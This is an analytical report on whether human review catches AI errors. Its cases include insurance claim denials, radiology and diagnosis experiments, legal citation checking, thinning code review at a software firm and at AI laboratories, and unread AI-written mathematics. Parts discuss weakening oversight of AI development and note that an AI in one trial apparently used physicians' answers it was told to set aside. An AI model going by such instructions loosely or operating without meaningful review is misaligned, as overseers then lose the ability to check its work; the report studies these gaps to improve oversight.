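In 2014, Poland began using a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups. An employment-office clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software calculated a profile that determined what kinds of help the person could get. People in the third group, whom the system rated furthest from finding work, could get very little help.

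Clerks in Poland could change the profile a computer assigned to an unemployed person. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Critics have blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

It seems unlikely that the software was nearly always right, because it used a short questionnaire to judge something as complicated as a person's chances of finding work. But nobody had an independent record of the right profile for each person, so the 0.58% could still mean that it was. The figure may also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who expected the software to assign the wrong profile could have changed an answer before it calculated the result. Poland stopped using the profiles in 2019, after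 its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that part of the scheme lacked a proper basis in statute.

Clerks in a Polish employment office had no obvious profit to protect, which suggests that insurers' greed does not explain every weak review. The usual explanations for the clerks' behaviour mostly concern their working conditions. A clerk with a queue and a supervisor who dislikes exceptions has good reasons to accept the profile even if she suspects it is wrong.

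### Who pays for a missed error?

When an insurer's doctor approves a wrong refusal, the patient pays unless she appeals, and her plan keeps the money.

ProPublica's documents show that in 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It had been paying for every such test without review. Cigna estimated that the change would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, 17,800 ordinary refusals would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the change would save. By this rough calculation, the change would save money only if each refusal cost less than about $135 to process.

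The same figures show why an insurer might not want to catch its own mistakes. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal. Suppose that every appeal against a wrong refusal succeeds and costs $300 to handle. The average wrong refusal then saves

$$0.95 \times \$135 - 0.05 \times \$300 \approx \$113$$

When a doctor catches the mistake, the insurer loses the $113 saving and also has to pay for her time. This leaves out lawsuits, fines and customers who switch insurers, and the effects of fines and lost customers may be small for bills of a few hundred dollars. Cigna also administers many plans for employers, who may pay the claims themselves. The employer would then keep the saving from a refusal, though Cigna could still win business by keeping costs down.

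Management can also push doctors to work faster. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica doesn't mention any measure of how many wrong refusals the doctors caught.

Muney argues that requiring doctors to review each refusal would mean hiring many more of them, which would make health care more expensive. He has a point. If 1% of refusals were wrong, a doctor would have to read 100 files on average to find one mistake, and it might be cheaper for everyone to pay small claims without checking them. That expense could justify paying claims automatically, or refusing them automatically and saying so, but it doesn't justify having a doctor sign a refusal without opening the file.

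PxDx is poor evidence about the limits of human ability because, if ProPublica's account is right, Cigna didn't ask its doctors to look for errors or give them time to do it. Taib and colleagues' radiologists could see the images and had no employer who gained from a missed cancer, but they still overlooked most of the cancers that the AI had missed. Better incentives would probably improve claims review, but the mammography results suggest that they wouldn't make it reliable.

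An insurer could test this by giving the same doctors the full files and ten minutes per file, then having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of their decisions. No published evidence on PxDx or nH Predict comes from such a test.

### Do laws that require a doctor's decision help?

When patients sued Cigna, California law already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to refuse or change a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors approved or denied the claims. A rule about who decides is easy to satisfy formally if it doesn't specify what that person must do to reach a decision.

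California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more specific. It forbids any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. The wording is broad enough to cover a simple matcher like PxDx, whether or not it is called AI. The clinician who decides must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, medical history.

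Two other state laws took effect in 2026. Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits using an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for such a refusal. This requirement is weaker, because a doctor's brief approval might count as a second basis.

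None of these three laws sets a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of decisions per day. California's law comes closest to requiring a minimum of evidence because it lists what the clinician must consider, but it doesn't say how an insurer should prove that she considered it. A minimum time would also be flawed, because a doctor can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it, and some refusals, such as one for an expired policy, need only a few seconds.

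State laws also don't cover everyone. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage plans, like those in the UnitedHealth case, follow federal rules instead. In guidance from February 2024, the US Medicare agency said these plans may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone. They have to assess the individual patient's condition first.

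Courts may easily decide that a doctor who reviewed a file for 1.2 seconds had not "considered" the patient's history. The question would be much harder if the doctor had opened each file for 30 seconds, and an insurer that wanted to keep its costs down could set its targets for review time with that in mind.

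## Which changes make human review work better?

A law that requires a doctor to consider each patient's file doesn't ensure that she notices the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested several changes that might help reviewers notice more of them. They have also asked the more basic question of whether adding a person gives better results than the AI alone.

### When does the pair beat the better of the two?

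*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

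People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The pair did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

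It wasn't clear that the losses would persist, because the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022–23, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering 420 papers on generative AI, again found that pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.35). People gained a lot when the AI was stronger but not when they were stronger, so the more encouraging half of the earlier result may not hold for generative AI. AI agents did most of the work for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

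These averages count all errors equally. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she stops the few errors that do the most harm.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who commits to her own answer before seeing the AI's can use any disagreement between the two to see where to look again. If she sees the AI's answer first, it can become her starting point, and she may look only for reasons to keep it.

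*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested 199 people recruited online, who had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to either answer the question themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately were right 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to do one of these things first and 49% for those who had no AI. The three requirements worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

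Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with an obstacle and 56% without. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people who met an obstacle were accurate less often, about 67% of the time compared with 72%. They rejected more of the AI's mistakes but apparently also more of its correct suggestions. If the AI erred on only one item in 50, an obstacle with the same effects would be worthwhile only if accepting a mistake did roughly ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct suggestion.

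Experts show a similar pattern. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start agreed with 71% of its flags, compared with 65% for those who gave a provisional answer first. On the findings with the most reliable ground truth, answering first raised the share of the AI's errors they caught from 62% to 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. After giving a provisional answer, the radiologists changed it in only 5% of their disagreements with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

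The Milan breast radiologists, by contrast, often abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, even after giving their own opinion first. Judging first can therefore make reviewers too stubborn in one setting, yet fail to stop them from accepting the AI's errors in another.

Judging before seeing the AI's opinion added little time in the experiments. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image either way. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 US physicians. Those who judged first took 688 seconds per case and those who saw the AI's opinion first took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure raised the judge-first group's time to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than the other group's. Both groups scored about equally well overall, but physicians who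 saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

All these people had to study the whole case anyway. A lawyer can't form an independent view of a brief without doing much of the research she wanted the AI to do. A doctor answering a patient's message could form a quick view of her own by reading the message and noting whether it sounds urgent before she opens the AI's draft.

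The AI's analysis also needs to be independent of the reviewer's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who assessed the case before seeing the AI's analysis then pasted their answers into the AI. It had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it used them anyway. If so, its agreement with a physician was weaker evidence that the physician was right.

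Forcing people to think doesn't always work, and they may dislike it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three measures meant to make them think failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In the carbohydrate experiment, the people who most liked and trusted the AI did worst when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose a design.

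### When do explanations help?

An AI's explanation could help a reviewer see where the AI went wrong, or it could mislead her by making a wrong answer sound convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 published cases. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats.

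| What the radiologists saw | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

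Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, but the last column gives little support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as without it.

Some of the gain came from GPT-4 being more accurate. When asked to reason step by step, it diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly, which can account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the top and bottom rows. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but there was no significant advantage on cases where GPT-4's answers and explanations were right in every format or wrong in every format.

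The list of five diagnoses seems to have done harm. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists who see a list stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. The comparison is rough, though, because the cases GPT-4 got wrong differed between formats.

Other experiments suggest that explanations are likely to help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong advice. It also cites a set of five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Quoting the relevant line of a contract makes checking easier, but a paragraph of plausible medical reasoning may not, because judging it takes most of the expertise needed to solve the problem.

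In the carbohydrate experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Its mistakes came from overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so a person could spot them by noticing what was missing from the list. Few did. (Nobody saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made things worse.)

The meta-analyses don't settle whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found that they had no significant effect, while the update found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Studies with explanations may differ in other ways, so the update doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain.

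Another option is to have the AI describe what it found without recommending a decision. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental-health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI made both groups choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged features of the situation, people's decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without it. But they may have ignored the flags, in which case flags from a good AI wouldn't have helped either.

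### Why doesn't liability make everyone check?

In flight simulator studies in the late 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Holding professional pilots accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

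Lawyers are accountable for all the citations they file, but some still don't check them. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson quote a federal court in Indiana that called for higher penalties because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct."

A penalty works only if the lawyer thinks she is likely to incur it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of checking costs her $300, that a fake case would cost her $10,000 if anyone noticed, and that someone would notice half the time. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that her brief contains a fake case, she expects skipping the check to cost her $50 on average, so she skips it. If she knew the chance was 20%, the average cost would be $1,000 and she would check. Telling lawyers how often their tools invent cases might therefore do as much good as larger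 fines.

Liability also does less to improve review when several people share it, as at the Illinois law firm, or when an employer measures only speed, as Cigna's scorecards did. Even a reviewer looking hard for an error may be unable to see it. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

### Software that checks citations

Software can run a narrowly defined check every time, whether or not the lawyer is worried about a fine. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton built a test, LePhantomCite, from 1,300 excerpts, most of them from federal appeal briefs filed before lawyers widely used AI. They planted citation errors in the excerpts and asked AI models to find them. The best result came from GPT-5 working as an agent that could search legal databases and the web repeatedly before deciding.

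| Planted error | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation isn't exact | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Page numbers should be among the easiest things to check, but free databases often omit the official page numbering. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend free public access to court opinions, and suggest that courts screen documents when they are filed. The agent also found more than ten real mistakes that human authors had missed, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report that should have been to volume 276.

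Here too, real AI errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. The test also has no category for a missing case. A lawyer who stops reading cases once the software approves them is relying on its legal judgement, and on these figures the software would miss about one misrepresented case in six. That may be a lower miss rate than a hurried lawyer's but a higher one than a careful lawyer's.

### AI that looks for specific errors

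Finding an error in a long proof means searching all of it, whereas confirming a suspected error in one line may take only a few minutes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a system called OSVerify. One AI model splits a mathematical solution into parts and proposes possible errors in each part and in the whole. A second model receives the full solution with one proposed error at a time, and judges whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify rejects the solution if the estimated probability of a serious error is high enough, and human experts review the solutions that pass.

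The aim is to reject as many bad solutions as possible while rejecting very few good ones, because good solutions to hard problems are rare. If v is the share of solutions that are valid, R the share of invalid ones that the system rejects and F the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake, experts must read this many solutions for each valid one they receive:

$$1 + \frac{(1-v)(1-R)}{v(1-F)}$$

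The table applies this formula to results for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. It assumes that 5% of solutions are valid, and F is 5% except where there is no filter.

| Filter | Invalid solutions rejected | Solutions read per valid one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Asking one model 16 times and counting votes | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
| OSVerify with extra training for the judging model | 89.6% | 3.1 |

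On research-level problems, the version with extra training rejected only 62.3% of the invalid solutions. Nie and colleagues also set the rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested it on, so a user who has to set it in advance may reject more good solutions or fewer bad ones. They used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the AI to solve reliably.

A person could instead confirm the errors an AI proposes, so that checking would take less work without leaving the decision to a machine. Nie and colleagues didn't measure how well people do this, but their case studies suggest it can work. Using stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and human experts confirmed them. The preprints' main conclusions held after revision. This method can't catch errors that the AI never proposes.

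In most professional review, passing bad work is worse than rejecting good work. If software wrongly rejects a good draft letter to a patient, the doctor can write another, but a dangerous letter that passes may hurt someone. A hospital would therefore want to limit the share of bad drafts that pass and accept more false alarms. OSVerify's threshold could be adjusted to do this, but the results above show its performance when the threshold is set to limit how much good work it rejects.

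### Sending only uncertain cases to people

If the AI could tell when it was likely to be wrong, people could review only those cases. The trouble is that nobody would then look at the mistakes it makes confidently. If c is the share of errors that fall among the cases sent for review, and reviewers catch a share d of those, the overall detection rate is

$$c \times d$$

If 60% of errors reach reviewers (c) and reviewers catch 80% of those (d), they catch 48% of all errors. Even a perfect reviewer would catch only 60%. In the study of AI-written database queries described earlier, the automated checks held back fewer than half of the wrong answers for review, so a perfect reviewer would have missed more than half of them.

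Asking the AI the same question many times is one way to measure its confidence, but it has limits. Nie and colleagues asked a model to judge each solution up to 64 times and found that the share of bad solutions it could reject soon stopped rising. A model that misunderstands a proof the same way each time will give consistent answers even when they are wrong. Showing people the AI's confidence hasn't helped much either. It made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, and in the carbohydrate experiment it worked no better than an explanation alone.

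Routing can still work well when the AI's scores are informative and every case gets some review. In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist read even the exams with low risk scores. An organisation that can't review every case could re-examine a random sample of the cases the AI scored with high confidence, to at least estimate how many errors it was missing.

### Which remedies can keep up with more output?

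The remedies affect total review time differently. That time is V × L, where V is the number of items and L is the time per item. Judging first, allowing more time and holding people accountable all tend to increase L. They can help with errors that nobody anticipated, because the reviewer examines the case for herself. But an office whose reviewers are already fully occupied would have to hire more people or accept less work.

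Tools reduce L when they look up citations, link each claim to its source or propose specific errors for a person to confirm. The person still decides, but the tools mostly help with the kinds of error they look for.

Sending only uncertain cases to people reduces V, and so does filtering work with OSVerify. These methods save the most time when output grows quickly, but they require trusting another machine. When that machine clears work without human review, the share of errors caught in that work depends only on the machine's detection rate.

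A tool that saves a reviewer time can also replace her judgement, depending on how she uses that time. In the earlier example of a brief with 20 citations, software that confirms the cases exist saves the lawyer an hour. She could spend that hour reading three of the cases closely, or she could sign the brief sooner.

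## How closely is AI-written code and research reviewed?

The companies that would have to oversee advanced AI already approve large amounts of AI-written code, including code they use to build their next models. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in that code can end up in a trained model, where it may be undetectable, and that fixing it would require retraining the model.

Programmers usually change shared code through a pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of edits. In code review, someone other than the author reads the edits, comments on particular lines, and either signs off by approving them or asks for changes. Merging the pull request makes the edits part of the shared code, and many projects let authors merge without approval.

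Sites such as GitHub record every comment and approval, so researchers can measure how much review millions of code changes received. They can't calculate what share of errors reviewers caught, because the records don't list the errors in each change.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the work of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

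The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these percentages to approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
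| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Nearly all the other additional pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person. The company seems to have both reviewed pull requests less thoroughly and left more of them unreviewed.

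A reviewer may read a small, correct change and approve it without comment. But the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which should have given reviewers more to comment on.

Careful review also stayed slow. Among pull requests that got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before volume rose. The company's overall times fell in 2026 because more pull requests skipped this kind of review. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some pull requests automatically.

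Review became thinner across the whole company, not just for AI-written code, which by then was nearly all of the code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-authored ones as the others. They also wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-authored ones and took about 20% longer to finish reviewing them.

### Did the quality of the code hold up?

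Despite the thinner review, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against "a sudden drop in quality", but say they can't rule out harm to quality.

The merge rate is weak evidence, because lenient reviewers would merge more. The revert rate is better, but a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. If e is the share of merged changes with a serious error, and n is the share of those errors that somebody notices and reverts, then

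$$\text{revert rate} = e \times n$$

Suppose that e rises from 2% to 3% while n falls from 60% to 40%. The revert rate is 1.2% in both cases, although 50% more errors have reached the shared code. A fall in n could happen because fewer people have read the code, or because AI makes it quick to write a repair instead of reverting the change. Growth in the amount of work also lowers the revert rate a little, since this month's reverts can undo work from earlier months, when less was produced.

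The figures for bug fixes are less reassuring. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level was associated with 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones that AI had introduced. AI also gives pull requests clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole increase.

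The researchers also found that in the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other pull requests. But the developers were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they may just have been busier. This comparison would miss a bug that a colleague fixed, or one that took months to appear.

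An error that breaks the product at once would probably lead to a revert, so the flat revert rate is reasonable evidence that such errors didn't become much more common. It is of little use for judging whether there were more security holes or more code that will be hard to maintain. Bodkin and colleagues cite research from before coding agents in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects found after release. That is a reason to expect some loss of quality when people review less, unless the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for.

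### Can AI reviewers make up the difference?

Programmers often ignore what AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. The projects adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested but only 16.6% of those from AI agents. Of the conversations that AI reviewers started, 85% to 87% ended with the first comment.

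A low adoption rate means that AI review is not equivalent to human review, so the company's 84% can't simply replace the human coverage it lost. It doesn't mean that AI reviewers miss bugs. An AI that makes ten trivial suggestions and finds one serious bug could be well worth having, even if programmers ignore the trivial ones.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same team, covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. In projects that adopted AI agents gradually or quickly, reviews started by an agent or involving several agents reached decisions faster than reviews by people alone. Most combinations of people and AI also had more "review smells", warning signs such as a change of more than 500 lines or a decision that takes over two days.

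These smells are a poor measure of how many errors get through review. One is relying on the same reviewer for at least half of an author's pull requests, which happens automatically when a project has one AI review everything. Another is a lack of review, but a pull request reviewed only by an AI counts as reviewed. The study is decent evidence that AI reviewers speed up decisions, but only weak evidence about whether they make those decisions worse.

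### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories (collections of code) from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that had no trace of AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024. For those with a trace of AI, the median gap was 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when repositories count according to their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests:

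| June 2026 | AI traces | No AI traces |
|---|---|---|
| Human review rate, weighted by pull requests | 71% | 79% |
| Human review rate, weighted by contributors | 78% | 78% |

This suggests that the gap comes mainly from repositories that have many AI-written pull requests per contributor and review few of them. Most contributors seem to work in projects where AI-written code gets about as much human review as other code. The comparison could also hide a real difference, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. Only 17% of pull requests had a trace of AI use by mid-2026, so those without one must include some AI-written code.

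Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. The rate fell less, to around 40%, in repositories that were active throughout the study. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts only by volume and didn't check whether AI had written the code, although their term for the accounts, "fleet operators", suggests people running many AI agents.

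Reviewers can also read less closely while the review rate stays stable. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for pull requests without AI traces, and to 36% of that level for those with them. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Larger pull requests explain most of the fall. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without AI traces grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Those with AI traces averaged about 770 lines and also received 1.1 comments. Some of the extra lines may be in automatically generated files, which the study counted but nobody would normally read.

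### How people review AI's pull requests

Studies of GitHub as a whole seem to disagree about whether people review AI-written code less, partly because they count different things as review.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, and only 16% had any recorded human participation. But in repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests in the data, people took part in 30.1% of the reviews for AI-written ones and 30.8% for human-written ones, counting those with no review as zero. The low overall figure may therefore have more to do with which projects use AI agents than with how people treat the agents' code. All these figures leave out silent approvals, so human review is probably more common than they suggest.

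About 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues therefore warn that counting every human comment as oversight would overstate how much people evaluate AI's work.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, used the same collection of AI-written pull requests and found a much larger difference:

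| Who submitted the merged pull request | No comment or review from another person |
|---|---|
| A person, with AI's help | 79% |
| An AI agent, from its own account | 2% |
| A person, with no recorded AI help | 20% |

The 2% is surprising, since one might expect people to pay least attention to code that an agent submits by itself. The figure may depend on whose name is on the pull request. When a programmer comments on a change she asked an agent to make, her comments count as another person's if the agent submitted it, but as the author's if she submitted it herself. The 79% therefore shows a lack of second reviewers, but programmers may have checked the AI's code carefully before submitting it.

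The gap between 79% and 20% is harder to dismiss. AI-assisted pull requests from contributors with no earlier code in the project took about four hours to merge on average and got the least feedback, whereas pull requests that newcomers wrote without AI got the most. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use AI for the easiest tasks. A few projects with many AI-assisted pull requests and little review could also account for much of the gap.

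When people do discuss AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. In the first study by Zhong and colleagues, human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on code from AI agents than on human-written code. The reviewers might have been more careful, or the code might have needed more correction. The figure covers only lines that somebody commented on, not those that reviewers approved silently. A study by He and colleagues counted rounds for whole pull requests at their company and found no increase.

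Many programmers would rather have the author do more of this work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience. Most of the reasoning it reports concerns accountability. Respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests outright, but they wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence that it works, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. The paper calls whatever is missing "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to supply it.

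Few popular GitHub projects require human involvement in AI contributions. In a study that Rahman and colleagues cite, 118 of the 1,000 most popular repositories had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies, or about 9% of all 1,000 repositories, required human involvement.

### What the AI laboratories say about their own code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A high share doesn't by itself mean poor review, since a company could have people read every line its AI writes.

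Anthropic also says that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. By its definition, Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". The person signs off on the work, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the definition doesn't require her to understand what she approves. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26% isn't an independent measurement.

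The company predicts that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A bottleneck is better for oversight than skipping review, because unreviewed work has to wait. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the bottleneck eased when more pull requests bypassed human review. A laboratory racing competitors would have a strong reason to let more code bypass review too.

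Some staff at the laboratories already seem to read little code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has said the company is at a stage that Bodkin and colleagues describe as automated development, with people stepping in only for exceptions.

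These are remarks by individuals, and people who post about working this way may be unusual. But none of the metrics the laboratories publish measures whether staff understand the output. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose "comprehension audits", in which researchers would have to explain their work to an auditor. Without data on how much code people read, outsiders can't tell whether review at the laboratories is better or worse than at the company that doubled its output.

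### Mathematics that nobody has read

AI-written mathematics raises the same problem, but mathematicians can use Lean for part of the checking. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 manuscripts (Eigner and colleagues counted 719), with Lean versions of about 42% of the main results.

If each manuscript has one main result, about 420 of those results have no machine-checked proof. If a specialist needed two days to check each one, checking them all would take one person nearly four years, and no one person has the expertise to check results from so many fields. The release of a manuscript is not evidence that a mathematician outside OpenAI has read it.

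Reading the unchecked results would probably turn up mistakes, since OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it reviewed. The main conclusions of those preprints held up, but 11 preprints are too few to show that nearly all of the unchecked results are true.

In September 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote about the "technical debt" of AI-generated mathematics. Programmers use the term for work that a shortcut leaves for later. An unread proof can create this debt when other results depend on it. If ten later papers use a theorem and someone then finds a gap in its proof, mathematicians have to repair the proof or re-examine all ten. Checking the proof before anyone built on it would have taken less work, but it would have required a mathematician with time to do it.

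## What do proposals for human sign-off on more capable AI assume?

Many of an advanced AI's actions could take effect immediately, whereas a theorem nobody has read does little harm until someone relies on it. Many safety proposals would therefore have a person approve such actions first. Some require only that this person have the authority to refuse, while others require the person to judge between two arguments they couldn't have written themselves.

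### Legal duties under the EU AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. A system usually counts as high-risk because of its use, such as assessing credit, and not because of how capable it is. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supplier must enable the people overseeing the system to:

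- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

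The duty about automation bias offers limited protection, because people can know about the bias and still be subject to it, as Sánchez's example of physicians trained in AI literacy suggests. People with the power to override an AI may also not use it, and staff in Polish employment offices almost never did.

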